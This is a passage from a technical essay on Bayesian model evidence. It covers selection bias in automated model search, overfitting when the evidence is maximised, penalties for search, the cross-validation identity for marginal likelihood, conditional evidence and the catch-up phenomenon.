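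Σ p(D) × q(D)/p(D) = Σ q(D) ≤ 1

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach K no more than 1/K of the time, because otherwise those occasions alone would push the average above 1. So a rival fixed in advance has at most a 1/K chance of beating the true model by a factor of K or more.

In the earlier coin example, the unknown-bias model beats the fair-coin model by 10 to 1 or more only when at least 16 of 20 tosses land the same way. A fair coin does that 1.2% of the time, well below the 10% that the bound allows. If someone writes down a memorising model before the tosses, it meets the bound exactly, because it has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of beating the fair-coin model by 2²⁰ to 1.

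*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) calls this the universal bound and traces it to work by Kerridge in 1963. It holds whatever parameter prior the rival uses. Robbins showed in 1970 that it also holds for an experimenter who checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it looks strong. If the true model has unknown parameters of its own, the bound holds only on average over their prior, and if the assumed true model is wrong, there is no guarantee.

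With N rivals, the chance that at least one wins by a factor of K is at most N/K. Keeping that chance to 1% or less requires a factor of 100 (4.6 nats) for a single rival and 10⁸ (18.4 nats) for a million. The requirement in nats grows only with the logarithm of N, so more data can usually meet it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model with that bias gains about 0.02 nats per toss over a fair-coin model, so the extra 13.8 nats for a million rivals take about 690 more tosses. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, they take 38.

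Lotfi and colleagues get the same logarithm from PAC-Bayes bounds, which are mathematical guarantees on a model's future prediction error. Some of these bounds improve as the evidence rises. Such a guarantee applies to a model chosen before seeing the data, and extending it to k models adds log k to the bound's complexity term. Tuning a continuous setting involves comparing infinitely many models, so the guarantee no longer holds.

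Candidates can have unequal shares of the model prior. Give candidate i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. The weighted mixture Σ wᵢqᵢ(D) is a single model fixed in advance, so the 1/K bound applies to it. No term can exceed the whole sum, so the chance that any candidate's weighted Bayes factor reaches K is also at most 1/K, however long the list. On an infinite list, for example, candidate i could have weight 1/[i(i+1)]. For the weighted Bayes factor to reach K, the first candidate's unweighted log Bayes factor would then have to exceed ln K by 0.7 nats, and the thousandth's by 13.8.

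These prior weights can also favor a wrong model over the true one. If the true model is on the list with weight w, the probability that a rival's posterior odds against it reach K can be as high as 1/(Kw). A true law with a prior weight of one in a million can therefore easily be outranked until the data are strong.

The winner's lead is also a poor guide to its quality. Suppose each rival's log Bayes factor against the true model is normally distributed across datasets, with mean −2 and standard deviation 2. (With these numbers the average Bayes factor is exactly 1.) A typical rival trails the true model by a factor of about seven. But the best of 1,000 independent rivals leads by about 4.5 nats, and the best of a million by about 7.7 nats, or more than 2,000 to 1. On a fresh dataset of the same size, that last winner would trail by 2 nats on average. This 9.7-nat difference is selection-induced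 bias, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality because the search chose it for that score.

### When the proposer has seen the scores

The derivation holds only if q is the same distribution for every dataset. If the proposer writes its model after seeing the data, each dataset D has its own distribution q_D, and the sum Σ q_D(D) can be far larger than one. If each model memorises the tosses, every term is 1 and the sum is 2²⁰.

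An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most one under the null hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses Markov's inequality to turn e-values into tests. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, stress that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to an experiment that guarantees this bound on its average. The likelihood ratio for a candidate model written after the experiment has no such guarantee. In Robbins's setting, the experimenter may use the data to decide when to stop, but not to rewrite the alternative hypothesis.

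A proposer that cannot see the data can still memorise it if it receives scores. In the example of the 20 tosses, the proposer's first model gives the first toss a 90% chance of heads and every other toss a 50% chance. Its evidence is 1.8 times the fair coin's if the first toss was heads and 0.2 times if it was tails, so the proposer can infer the toss from the score. It learns the other tosses from nineteen similar models, then proposes the memorising model as its twenty-first. With N = 21, the N/K formula would put the chance of a 2²⁰ lead at 0.002%, but this procedure succeeds every time. A cleverer proposer needs only one score, because it can give each toss a different bias, chosen so that every sequence produces a different score.

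N must count every model the proposer could have written had the data been different, which here is at least 2²⁰. A program that has scored 5,000 candidates therefore cannot set N to 5,000. Nobody designs a scientific proposer to decode its scores, but each score still contains some information about the noise in the dataset, and that information accumulates over a long loop.

The same objection applies to weights. If a language model rates each candidate's prior plausibility after the scoring, the bound could fail even if the ratings sum to one, because a different dataset would have led to higher ratings for different candidates.

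Feedback does no harm if the list of candidates and their weights are fixed before the data are collected. The bound covers every candidate on the list at once, so it doesn't matter which ones the search visits or why. If someone had assigned each memorising model a weight of 1 in 2²⁰ before the tosses, that weight would have cancelled the lead of whichever one the proposer found. Fresh data also solve the problem, because a model from a finished search is already fixed when the new measurements begin. On those measurements, a lead of only 4.6 nats is enough for a 1% guarantee.

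### What happens when programs maximise the evidence

Most of the experiments on this problem use Gaussian processes, because a computer can calculate their evidence exactly in regression. These experiments tune continuous settings and do not write new equations, but they maximize the evidence as an automated model search would.

Tuning a model to maximise the evidence often works. A common method, automatic relevance determination, gives each input its own length scale, which is roughly how far that input must change before the prediction changes much. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, fits 120 observations that depend on only one of two inputs. Maximising the evidence gives the relevant input a length scale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant input one of about 140, which effectively removes the irrelevant input from the model. MacKay used the neural-network version to win a 1993 energy-forecasting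 contest with about 150 entrants. But Cai also notes that other researchers found as early as 2004 that the method can overfit.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured this on 13 classification problems. They compared a Gaussian process with one length scale for all inputs to one with a separate scale for each input. The single-scale version is a special case of the other, so the flexible version's best settings are at least as good. Cawley and Talbot split most of the datasets into training and test sets in 100 ways, and tuned both versions on each training set by maximising an approximation to the evidence.

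The flexible version had higher average evidence on all 13 problems but made more errors on the test data in nine of them. Although some of those nine differences were tiny, others were large, as these five problems show.

| Problem | Inputs | Training examples | Gain in log evidence from separate scales | Test error, one scale | Test error, separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 20 | 400 | 29.9 nats | 4.4% | 8.6% |
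| Heart | 13 | 170 | 5.7 nats | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Waveform | 21 | 400 | 14.7 nats | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Image | 18 | 1,300 | 81.2 nats | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Splice | 60 | 1,000 | 122.7 nats | 11.6% | 8.6% |

On the ringnorm problem, a lead of 30 nats, which would normally count as overwhelming, came with almost twice as many errors. Cawley and Talbot explain that any score computed from a finite sample varies by chance, and that adjusting many settings can improve the score by fitting chance features of the sample. They found the same effect when they tuned by cross-validation. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 10% of cases, settings chosen this way generalised worse than the default or the first ones tried.

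Lotfi and colleagues show the same failure in a far more flexible model, where a neural network set the prior's average curve. They drew 100 evenly spaced points from a known Gaussian process and trained on the first 50. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units, which added about 2,700 adjustable numbers. A model with a constant average was also imprecise beyond the training range, but its uncertainty looked reasonable, unlike that of the network version. Lotfi and colleagues note that earlier researchers had proposed a similar model and argued that its Bayesian basis would help against overfitting. They also criticise MacKay's advice to look for new model structures with higher evidence whenever evidence and generalisation disagree, because following it can make the overfitting worse.

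Deep kernel learning is a harder test because its complexity penalty does depend on the network. The method passes the inputs through a neural network, applies a Gaussian process to the network's outputs, and usually trains all the weights by maximising the evidence. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) tests it on 200 points with a single input. The fitted curve was jagged and swung wildly outside the range of the data. The same network overfitted less when trained in the ordinary way, by minimising squared error.

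Ober and colleagues then varied how closely the training followed the objective. Training on small random batches of data adds noise to each step, and larger batches reduce it. On the Power regression dataset, training on all the data at each step reached an evidence bound of 0.57 nats per data point, against 0.25 for small batches, but the small batches gave better log predictive scores. They also trained networks to predict age from 23,708 photographs of faces. Doubling the batch size raised the evidence bound from 1.03 to 1.43 nats per image, while the log predictive score fell from −4.7 to −10.4. The typical error in predicted age improved slightly, so the larger batches mainly harmed the model's uncertainty estimates. These are averages of three runs, and the predictive scores varied considerably between runs.

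Ober and colleagues argued that once training finishes, the part of the evidence that measures fit has the same value for every kernel, so the complexity penalty decides between kernels, and a flexible network can lower that penalty by making all the data points strongly correlated. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a reply from the researchers who introduced deep kernel learning, shows that the quality of the fit still affects the network's weights, because the overall scale of the fitted function changes with them. Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would also apply to ordinary kernels, which would then produce nearly straight lines, and in practice they do not. This is a good objection to the explanation, but it does not change the measurements. Wilson and colleagues accept that maximising the evidence can overfit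 when it ignores uncertainty about the settings, but they maintain that careful training often gives good results.

### Charging for the search

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the log evidence for each tuned setting. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Automatic Kernel Search for Gaussian Processes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built kernels for battery data by adding and multiplying five basic ones. They warn that maximised evidence favours kernels with more settings. They tried a penalty of 1 nat per setting and one of half the logarithm of the number of data points per setting, as in the Bayesian information criterion. The larger penalty gave the best balance of accuracy and computing time in their two examples. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) shows that, for ordinary fitted likelihoods, each extra parameter adds a bias of 1 nat on average, whether or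 not the parameter is useful.

In a rough calculation from Cawley and Talbot's average figures, the larger deduction would select the single-scale version on 12 of the 13 problems. It would select the version with fewer test errors on 10, compared with four for the unadjusted evidence. It gets the splice problem wrong because it subtracts 204 nats from a real improvement of 123.

A penalty per setting does not account for the number of different models the search could reach, so the model prior has to. The minimum description length principle makes this concrete by treating a model as part of a message that first states the model and then uses it to encode the data. A model that gives the data probability P can encode them in about −log₂ P bits. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that any code fixed in advance has less than a 2⁻ᵏ chance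 of shortening a record of fair-coin tosses by more than k bits. This is the 1/K bound again, with K = 2ᵏ. Someone who has already seen the tosses can invent a code that sends them as a single "1". The memorising model needs no bits for the data, but stating which of the 2²⁰ memorising models it is takes 20 bits, as many as sending the 20 tosses directly.

Every unambiguous code for models corresponds to a set of weights that total at most one, so a search over programs could penalize each program for its length. A fixed penalty per character would be severe. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, it would be 600 bits, or 416 nats, for a 100-character program. The language model that proposes the programs could supply more sensible weights. Its probabilities for all the complete texts it could write total at most one, so a valid weight for a program is the probability that the proposer would have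 written it before receiving any data or feedback. The later search could use any amount of feedback, provided that the weights came from a frozen copy of the original proposer. This would fail if the proposer's training text had included the dataset.

Statisticians have worked out the penalty for a large search in most detail for regression, where the task is to choose which variables to include. In 2008 Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed an extended Bayesian information criterion. For a model that uses k of p possible variables, it increases the usual penalty by the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k variables from p, multiplied by a constant between zero and one. There are 166 million ways to choose three variables from 1,000, so the extra penalty is 18.9 nats when the constant is one. With 100 data points, the usual penalty for those three variables is 6.9 nats.

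Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, explain why the Occam factor cannot limit the number of false discoveries as the list of candidate variables grows. The Bayes factor between two particular models stays the same however many other variables the analyst considers. Giving every model the same prior probability does not help either, because it amounts to assuming that about half of all the candidate variables matter. Scott and Berger credit Jeffreys with recognizing in 1939 that the model prior must correct for selection.

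Their preferred version treats the fraction of variables that matter as unknown, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Every model size then has the same total probability, split equally among the models of that size. The penalty for adding a variable therefore grows automatically with the number of candidates. The prior favours the empty model over any particular one-variable model by 30 to 1 with 30 candidates, and by 60 to 1 with 60.

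Scott and Berger tested this on simulated data with ten real variables and up to 90 useless ones. With equal model priors, the number of useless variables with a posterior probability above one half rose from 0 to 10 as more were added. With the adjusted prior, it was never more than 1, but more real variables were missed. When all 90 useless variables were included, only four of the ten real variables were identified with the adjusted prior, compared with seven with equal priors. The probability of one real variable with a moderate effect fell from 91% to 34% as useless variables were added. These results come from a single simulated dataset, but any penalty for search will sometimes lead to real effects being rejected.

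The Bayesian machine scientist applies a penalty of this kind to formulas. In *A Bayesian machine scientist*, Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020) point out that if a search can consider enough formulas, some complicated one will fit any finite dataset closely, even with very few parameters. They call this structural overfitting. Penalizing parameters cannot prevent it, because it comes from the number of formulas the search can consider. Their system therefore scores each formula by adding its log prior to its approximate log evidence. The prior reproduces how often each operation, such as a sine or a logarithm, appears in their collection of formulas from Wikipedia, and how much that count varies from formula to formula. Otherwise it assumes as little as possible.

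They tested the system on 400 noisy points from a formula that was not in the collection, x₁(θ₁ + x₂)cos(x₁)/(θ₂ log θ₂). It gave the correct formula the best score and could do so with as few as 100 points. Three other programs failed with all 400 points and tended to return overfitted formulas. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) later used a simpler target, the constant 31 plus noise, with between 10 and 1,000 points. Their system found the constant every time. PySR, a popular program that balances error against complexity by a rule of thumb, never found it with its default settings, partly because its rule cannot select the simplest formula available. The other programs in both tests use quite different scores, so the comparisons do not separate the benefit of the model prior from that of the evidence.

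Guimerà and colleagues also say that the prior stops mattering once there are enough data, because the log evidence grows with the number of observations and the log prior does not. This is true of any fixed set of formulas, but if the search can keep producing longer models as the data accumulate, a prior is always needed. After 1,000 tosses, the evidence for the memorising model is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that for the fair coin, and only a prior of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cancels that advantage.

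### Whether maximising is to blame

Many Bayesians would reply that the evidence itself is sound and that all these failures come from maximising it. Probability theory assigns each model a posterior probability, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the top scorer and discard the rest. Someone who puts a prior on every model and setting, and then averages over all of them, avoids the inflated score that comes from selecting a winner. If the truth really is a draw from that prior, models with a posterior probability of 90% are right nine times in ten, even if a search picked them out for scoring well.

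The experiments support this reply. When Ober and colleagues drew many plausible sets of network weights from the posterior instead of choosing the best set, the overfitting on their 200-point example disappeared. On the photographs of faces, an approximate version of the same treatment raised the log predictive score to 0.42, compared with −4.7 for the best version that maximised the evidence bound. Scott and Berger found a similar contrast between maximising and averaging in the choice of model prior. A common shortcut estimates the fraction of useful variables by maximising the evidence. If the model with every variable has the highest evidence, even slightly, the shortcut gives it a posterior probability of exactly 1. Putting a prior on the fraction avoids this.

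In these cases, however, the full set of possibilities was fixed before there were any data. The network had a fixed number of weights and the regression a fixed list of variables, so a prior could cover them all. A search that writes its own programs has no such list unless someone supplies one, and averaging over the models it happens to find is no substitute. Suppose a search has found the fair coin and one memorising model, and gives them equal prior weight. The average then puts 99.9999% of its weight on the memorising model, which is hardly different from choosing it. The calculation omits the other million or so memorising models, which failed so completely that the search never recorded them. In a search of this kind, the missing prior contributes at least as much to overfitting as maximising the evidence does.

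Even with a full prior, the nine-in-ten rate holds only on average over laws drawn from that prior, so it depends on how well the prior matches the world. A collection of Wikipedia formulas is a rough guide to which laws govern a system that nobody has yet explained. If the right law uses operations that are rare in the collection, it starts with a low prior probability, and a more conventional wrong formula can keep a high posterior probability until the data are strong enough to outweigh the prior.

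## Why the model with the highest evidence may not predict best

Suppose a search avoids the problems of the last section by comparing only two models, both written down before the experiment, and computing their evidence exactly. The case for maximising evidence still depends on its third premise, that the model with the higher evidence also predicts better. This premise may fail because the evidence consists entirely of a model's predictions, and the model makes many of them before it has learned much from the data.

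### Evidence as a running total of forecasts

The probability of two observations is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Repeating this step for n observations y₁ to yₙ and taking logarithms gives

log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term scores a one-step-ahead forecast. The tenth term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the tenth observation after its parameter prior is updated on the first nine. That probability averages the model's predictions over the updated parameter distribution.

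For the coin of unknown bias from the first section, a uniform prior gives a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) for heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses. If the tosses come up heads, heads, tails, the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 in turn, and the product is 1/12. If they come up tails, heads, heads, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the product is again 1/12. The order changes the individual forecasts but not their product, provided that the model treats the order of the data as uninformative.

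### A sum of cross-validation scores

Leave-p-out cross-validation hides p of the n data points, fits the model to the rest, and scores the log probability it gives to each hidden point. It does this for every possible choice of p points and averages the results. Call the average score per hidden point S(p). Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that

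log p(D) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

so the log evidence is the sum of the cross-validation scores for every size of hidden set. For the three tosses above, S(1) is −0.924, S(2) is −0.868, and S(3), where the model forecasts each toss from no data at all, is −0.693. They add up to −2.485, which is the logarithm of 1/12.

The proof uses a table with one row for each of the n! orderings of the data. Each row lists the n one-step forecast scores for that ordering, which add up to the log evidence. Since every row has the same sum, the column averages also add up to the log evidence. Each column average is a leave-p-out score. For example, the tenth column contains the scores of forecasts made from nine points, and across all the orderings it covers every combination of nine training points and one remaining point equally often. Its average is therefore the leave-p-out score with nine training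 points, S(n−9).

A set of 100 data points has about 10³⁰ possible hidden sets, and a single integral tests the model on all of them. Fong and Holmes also show that, within a broad class of scores, only the log score has a running total that does not depend on how the data are ordered or grouped. *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) finds a similar identity for a common machine-learning method that hides random parts of each input and trains the model to fill them in. With a suitable cumulative score, this method also maximises the evidence.

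The theorem supports the third premise, but it also shows where the premise can fail. People normally fit a model to all n points and then use it to predict a new one. Only S(1), the leave-one-out score, closely resembles that task, but the sum gives the same weight to S(n), which involves no learning.

### The cost of the early forecasts

Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms in the log evidence score forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. A log score has no lower limit, so a few very bad early forecasts can outweigh a long run of forecasts slightly better than a rival model's. A vague prior produces such bad forecasts because it spreads the first predictions over a huge range. Their low scores are how the Bartlett effect, the penalty for a wide prior, enters the log evidence.

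They demonstrate it with 100 data points scattered around the line 1 + 0.5x, with noise of standard deviation 1. The candidates are a constant, a line and a quadratic. The intercept has the same vague prior in every row of the table, but the prior variance of the other coefficients changes from row to row. In the last four rows, the score includes only forecasts made after a training phase and is rescaled to 100 data points for comparison.

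| Score | Prior variance | Constant | Line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log evidence | 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| Log evidence | 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| Log evidence | 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| After training on 10 points | 1 | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| After training on 10 points | 10,000 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |
| After training on 50 points | 10,000 | −153.21 | −149.68 | −150.08 |
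| After training on 90 points | 10,000 | −153.06 | −149.35 | −149.53 |

With a prior variance of 10,000, the evidence favours the constant over the true line by 2 nats, or about 7 to 1. Undoing the rescaling shows that the line loses 4.6 nats to the constant over the first ten forecasts and gains 2.6 nats over the other ninety. A forecaster using the two models would have done better with the line from early on.

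The same thing can happen with real data. Fong and Holmes used 332 records from a standard diabetes dataset to test whether a measure of family history improves predictions based on blood glucose and blood pressure. Under one prior, the evidence favours including family history by 1.1 nats. Multiplying the prior variance by ten makes the evidence equal with and without family history, although its estimated effect hardly changes. The score after a training phase favours including it by about the same margin under both priors.

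### Conditional evidence

The score after a training phase is an average of log conditional evidence. To compute conditional evidence, one updates the model on the first m points and then takes its evidence for the remaining ones:

p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ) = ∫ p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ|θ) p(θ|y₁, …, yₘ) dθ

The logarithm of this quantity is the running total without its first m terms. Unlike the full evidence, this quantity depends on which points come first, so Fong and Holmes average its logarithm over many randomly chosen training sets. The intrinsic Bayes factor has the same form but uses the fewest training points that make an improper prior proper. Fong and Holmes suggest training on a tenth or a half of the data, or on about ten points per parameter.

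Conditional evidence is often easier to compute than full evidence. A program can estimate either by averaging the likelihood over randomly drawn parameter values. Values drawn from a vague prior almost never fit the data, but values drawn after some training usually fit fairly well.

The choice of m is a compromise, because a long training phase removes most of the penalty for useless terms along with the penalty for a vague prior. In the last three rows of the table, the line's lead over the quadratic shrinks from 1.4 nats to 0.4 and then 0.2 as the training phase grows. Training on 90 points puts the quadratic's extra coefficient close to zero, so the quadratic forecasts almost as well as the line. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 result by Jun Shao that leave-one-out scores can keep selecting models that are too large no matter how much data there is.

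Averages over random splits can also be unstable. Fong and Holmes describe a dataset in which half the values are 0 and half are 1. A few splits put nearly all the zeros in the training set and nearly all the ones in the test set, and the model scores so badly on these rare splits that they can dominate the average. Fong and Holmes suggest that a median might be more stable.

### Fourier curves and image classifiers

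In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues reported a case in which the right model has lower evidence than a wrong one, although its prior is not absurd. They built a curve from nine sine and nine cosine waves of increasing frequency, with smaller coefficients for the higher frequencies, and measured it at 100 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. One candidate model had all nine frequencies and the other had only the first three. Both gave every coefficient a normal prior with standard deviation 1.

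The nine-frequency model contains the truth and fits the curve much better, but its log evidence is 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. (Log evidence can be positive for continuous data because probability densities can exceed 1.) The evidence therefore favors the three-frequency model, which is too simple, by about 65 billion to 1. The nine-frequency model forecasts better after about 50 data points, but its evidence does not overtake the three-frequency model's until 297 points.

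The conditional evidence for the last 15 points favours the nine-frequency model. Lotfi and colleagues report a score of 28.9 for it and 11.45 for the simpler model, but the 28.9 looks like a mistake, because neither model can score more than about 21 nats on 15 points if both assume the true noise level.

The problem was that the prior on the high-frequency coefficients was too wide. The ninth pair of coefficients had a true standard deviation of 1/81, but the prior's standard deviation was 1, which is 81 times larger. Lotfi and colleagues also tried a nine-frequency model whose priors narrowed with frequency in the same way as the spread of the true coefficients. Its fit was almost identical to that of the first nine-frequency model, but its evidence was about as high as the three-frequency model's, and it forecast well from both small and large samples.

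They then compared 25 neural networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories. They estimated each network's evidence with the Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution of the weights after training as a bell curve around the best fit. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher evidence tended to classify new photographs more accurately. With wider priors the correlation became negative, even though the prior's width had little effect on accuracy. Conditional evidence correlated positively with accuracy at every prior width tested, but the largest plain convolutional networks scored too low because they were overconfident.

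When Lotfi and colleagues chose a separate prior width for each layer by maximizing the evidence, the evidence correlated positively with accuracy across the networks. With a single tuned width for all layers, the correlation remained negative among the plain convolutional networks. In 1992, MacKay had similarly found only a weak correlation until he gave each layer its own width. Lotfi and colleagues object that the theory provides no rule for how many widths to tune, and that tuning too many would cause overfitting.

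The image study counts less strongly against the third premise than the Fourier example does. The Laplace approximation penalises networks for their number of weights in a way that exact evidence does not, so some of the negative correlation may come from the approximation. The comparison was also uneven. To compute the conditional evidence, Lotfi and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the data, used another 5% to adjust the estimated uncertainty in its weights, and scored it on the remaining 15%. They made no such adjustment for the ordinary evidence. The Fourier example has neither problem because its evidence is exact.

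Conditional evidence also worked well as a training objective. Lotfi and colleagues used it to train deep kernel models, the combination of a neural network and a Gaussian process described in the last section. With few training examples, these models predicted better than ones trained to maximise the full evidence, but the difference disappeared as the number of examples grew.

### The catch-up phenomenon

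In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) call a long delay like the one in the Fourier example the catch-up phenomenon. They illustrate it with two models of the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One model predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The book uses 84 different symbols, so the first model has about 7,000 parameters to learn and the second about 586,000.

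Over the first 26,000 characters, the smaller model builds up a lead of 7,200 bits, or about 5,000 nats. After that the larger model predicts better, but its evidence doesn't catch up until about character 58,000. For the 32,000 characters in between, the evidence overwhelmingly favours the model that is now predicting worse. Van Erven and colleagues explain that the evidence depends on each model's total score so far, whereas a forecaster needs to know which model's score is currently growing faster. In a 2008 version of the paper, which used *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, the larger model began to predict better at about 100,000 characters and its evidence caught up at about 310,000.

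The phenomenon can also occur without crude models or thousands of parameters. Van Erven and colleagues consider measurements with noise of standard deviation 1 and a true mean of θ. One model fixes the mean at zero, and the other estimates it. Ignoring a small true mean adds θ²/2 nats to the first model's average loss per forecast. Estimating the mean from n measurements adds about 1/(2n) nats to the second model's average loss, because the estimate is imprecise. If θ is 0.1, the two increases are equal at n = 100, and the second model forecasts better from then on. But by then it has accumulated a deficit in log evidence that grows with the logarithm of n, plus whatever the width of its prior adds.

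The table shows how many measurements each score needs, on average, before it favours the second model.

| Score | Measurements needed when θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Actual quality of the next forecast | about 100 |
| Evidence, prior standard deviation 1 | about 530 |
| Evidence, prior standard deviation 100 | about 1,560 |
| Conditional evidence after training on the first 10% | about 250 |
| Conditional evidence after training on the first 50% | about 136 |
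| Conditional evidence after training on the first 90% | about 103 |

Conditional evidence shortens the delay but does not remove it, because it still includes some points from the period when the simpler model predicted better. Training on 90% of the data almost removes the delay, but leaves few points to score. With 200 measurements, the last 20 favour the better model by only 0.05 nats on average, and this difference varies by about half a nat by chance. Averaging over many splits reduces the noise only partly, because all the splits use the same 200 measurements.

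### Kirsch's critique

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues more generally that conditional evidence can rank models wrongly. A model can forecast badly because its prior conflicts with the data or because its equations cannot express the true process. The first problem shrinks as data accumulate, but the second remains. When one model has the better prior and the other has the better equations, the first model forecasts better early on and the second model later. Any score that adds up forecasts over a stretch of data may therefore choose the model that will forecast worse from then on. Kirsch demonstrates this on a simple regression problem with binary outcomes, and warns that the amount of data needed to avoid the problem "can still be a lot".

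Kirsch also distinguishes conditional evidence, which scores the held-out points jointly, from an ordinary test, which scores each point separately after training. With joint scoring, the model learns from each held-out point before predicting the next. The two scores can disagree for small samples, and the ordinary test is closer to how most people use a fitted model. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, Kirsch's longer review for a machine-learning conference in 2024, questions how useful conditional evidence is for deep learning in particular.

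Lotfi and colleagues address some of these points in the extended version of their paper. They accept that joint and separate scores can differ considerably when a model is overconfident. They also report that an ordinary held-out score, computed from predictions averaged over plausible weights, correlated with the accuracy of the image classifiers about as well as conditional evidence did. They do not consider a resemblance to cross-validation a defect, and they recommend conditional evidence mainly because a program can use it to tune thousands of settings at once. That is a reasonable defence of its convenience, but the held-out result suggests that the improvement in the image study came from training the models before scoring them, which ordinary validation also does.

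### Switching between models

Van Erven and colleagues propose a different remedy, which keeps all the forecasts but drops the assumption that one model is best at every sample size. They put a prior on schedules for switching between models, such as "use the smaller model for the first 26,000 characters and the larger one after that". The evidence for a schedule is the product of the forecasts made by the model in use at each point, and the switch distribution averages this evidence over all schedules, weighted by their prior. To select a model, one adds up the posterior probabilities of the schedules that use each model for the next observation and picks the model with the highest total.

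Allowing for so many schedules requires few extra bits. One prior that van Erven and colleagues suggest gives a switch at observation n a weight of 1/[n(n+1)]. A switch at character 26,000 then takes about 29 bits, plus a few more for the choice of models and the number of switches, compared with the 7,200 bits it saves. Once the forecasts are available, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of models times the number of observations.

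Switching also helps with an old dilemma in statistics. If the true model is on the list, evidence and the Bayesian information criterion will usually find it with enough data, but their predictions can improve more slowly than the best possible rate. Leave-one-out scores and the related Akaike information criterion often achieve the best rate but may never settle on the true model. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, switching finds the true model and also achieves the best rate for the total error over a run of forecasts. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that, roughly speaking, no method can do both if it is judged by its error at each single sample size, which rules out a complete solution. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, show that switching comes very close when one of two models is a special case of the other, missing the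 best rate only by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size.

An automated search could use either remedy, although switching needs a full sequence of forecasts from every candidate, which may require refitting each model after every observation. Neither remedy helps if the proposer has already had access to the data. The memorising model from the last section gives every toss in the record a probability of 1, including those after the training phase, so its conditional evidence is perfect and there is no early deficit for switching to correct. Lotfi and colleagues also warn that maximising conditional evidence can overfit, because the search then fits the held-out points.

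### Two different questions

Finding the prior that probably generated the data is different from finding the fitted model that will predict best. Lotfi and colleagues think the evidence helps only with the first, so they accept its sensitivity to the prior. Fong and Holmes are less comfortable with this sensitivity, and think it may be inappropriate to penalise a model because an analyst has difficulty specifying a prior.

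For Mercury's orbit, a scientist needs to answer the first question. Once the fudged Newtonian theory has been fitted to the observed advance, it predicts nearly the same future advance as Einstein's theory, so new observations of Mercury could hardly separate the two. The evidence can separate them because only the Newtonian theory needed adjusting.

A scientist who searches thousands of formulas usually wants to know which one will describe the system once the constants have been measured. The priors on those constants are often defaults that nobody believes. When they are, a low score for the early forecasts mostly reflects the defaults.

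The model that predicts best can also be false. In the example with a true mean of 0.1, the false model that fixes the mean at zero forecasts better with 50 measurements than the model that contains the truth. A predictive score would correctly select it for forecasting, but a scientist who concluded from this that the mean is zero would be wrong. The evidence also favours the false model at that point, typically by about 3 to 1, but these are odds, so the true model still has a probability of roughly a quarter if both models started out equally probable.

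The two questions tend to have the same answer when the priors are realistic, as in the corrected Fourier model, or when the models have little to learn from the data. The answers also tend to agree when the dataset is very small or very large. With very few data, all the forecasts are early ones, and a model's prior largely determines how well it predicts. With enough data, the later forecasts outweigh the early ones, and the true model has the highest evidence if it is among the candidates. Between these extremes the answers can differ, as they did in the Fourier example. Lotfi and colleagues think that neural networks trained on tens of thousands of photographs are still far from the upper end of that middle range.

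Better priors can also make the choice between models less important. *To select or not to select* (2026) finds that, depending on the priors, choosing a simpler model can be unnecessary or even harmful to predictions. A search that has to rely on default priors can use Fong and Holmes's split as a simple check. The program can report the score for the early forecasts separately from the score for the rest, and flag any pair of models whose ranking differs between the two scores.

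## Candidates that are all wrong or that fit equally well

Most of the comparisons so far included the true model among the candidates. In real science the true model is usually missing, because equations leave things out and noise rarely has exactly the distribution a model assumes. Statisticians call this misspecification. The argument's fourth premise is that a good candidate is present and that the evidence can identify it. This premise can fail because every candidate is wrong, or because candidates with quite different meanings fit the data equally well.

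### The nearest of the wrong models

The usual measure of how wrong a model is, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the probability g(x) that the true process gives each outcome x with the model's probability f(x):

D(g, f) = Σ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x)]

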